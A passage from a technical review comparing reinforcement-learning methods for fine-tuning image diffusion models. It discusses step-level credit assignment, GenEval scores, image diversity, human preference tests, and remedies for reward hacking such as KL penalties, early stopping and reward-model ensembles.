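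Liao and colleagues say that CoCA tends to change the overall structure of images quickly, which could lead to excessive saturation and sharpening. They also show trajectories in which the layout forms earlier than with DDPO. Step-level credit may cause this, but the CoCA model also had a higher HPSv2 score, and DDPO might have changed in the same way with more training.

After PickScore training, Savani and colleagues' method tied with Flow-GRPO on GenEval without guidance and scored higher with guidance (0.71 against 0.68). In the guided comparison, it did better on pictures with two objects (0.85 against 0.82), counting (0.70 against 0.64) and position (0.29 against 0.24), and equally well in the other categories. Step-level credit therefore did not damage the skills GenEval tests and may have improved some of them.

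GenEval would not detect oversaturated colours or a generator that draws nearly the same correct picture every time, though. Savani and colleagues look for hacking and visible faults by comparing example images. The methods differ most clearly at training step 60, when the gap in reward is also largest, so these examples do not show whether a method learns better or only faster either.

### Diversity and human judgement

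A model's images can have high average quality but little diversity. Flow-GRPO, for example, produced nearly identical pictures after PickScore training without a KL penalty. DeQA cannot detect this because it rates one image at a time. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues measured diversity or asked people to compare images. For DenseGRPO, these omissions matter most after PickScore training, where its reward rose furthest above Flow-GRPO's.

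There is better evidence for other methods. People preferred images from B2-DiffuRL, PCPO and the early-step discount of Yang and colleagues to those from uniform credit. The B2-DiffuRL and PCPO studies also measured diversity, and found that images were no less diverse than with uniform credit. These studies tested branching and preset weights, so their results may not apply to training on gains.

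*Do Less, Achieve More* reports that people and ChatGPT both favoured AdaScope when they separately rated images on five qualities, including structure, detail and agreement with the prompt. The description omits whether the raters knew which method had made each image. The paper also gives examples of reward hacking under uniform credit. Images from DPOK had a purple tone, D3PO (which learns directly from preferences) kept producing grey backgrounds or the same pose, and DDPO put several scenes into one picture like a collage.

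A convincing human test would show people pairs of images from models with the same training reward and hide which method made each one. It would also need to show several images for each prompt side by side, because people can't judge diversity from a single pair.

### Whether the usual remedies help

A KL penalty limits the damage without removing its cause. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Among the images that can follow from one starting noise, the best policy under the penalty makes each image more or less likely in proportion to

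$$\pi^*(x_0)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{q(x_0)/\beta}\,e^{e(x_0)/\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ weakens the pull towards quality as much as the pull towards the error. If the step rewards have changed the objective, the distortion they introduce plays the same role as $e$, and the penalty reduces its effect without correcting it.

At equal reward, DPOK, which has a KL penalty, produced more varied images than DDPO and followed the prompts better, but its ImageReward was lower. The purple tone in DPOK's images suggests that a penalty does not prevent style hacking. The penalty clearly helped Flow-GRPO on GenEval, so how much a penalty helps depends on its strength and on the reward.

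Early stopping can prevent the worst outcomes. In the run by Sheng and colleagues that collapsed, a model saved beforehand would have kept its high PickScore. But stopping at a chosen reward is not enough. When TDPO was stopped at the same aesthetic score as DDPO, its ImageReward score had already fallen much further than DDPO's. A better rule would stop training when an independent measure of quality or diversity begins to fall. Even that rule cannot correct an objective that has pushed the generator in the wrong direction from the start.

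Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. If the errors of $n$ models are independent and equally large, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, and models built on CLIP probably share some. The CoCA experiments show no clear benefit from combining HPSv2 with CLIP. Training on both gave lower PickScore and aesthetic scores than training on HPSv2 alone, with and without CoCA. The HPSv2 score was also much lower, so this was not a comparison at equal reward.

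Combining reward models also does little to correct gains calculated from poor predictions. If a blurry prediction hides small lettering, every model scores an image without readable text, so averaging the scores keeps the error. More accurate completions address that problem. To reduce DenseGRPO's reward hacking, Deng and colleagues suggest a larger, more accurate reward model. It would have fewer flaws to exploit, but scoring an image at every step would take more compute.
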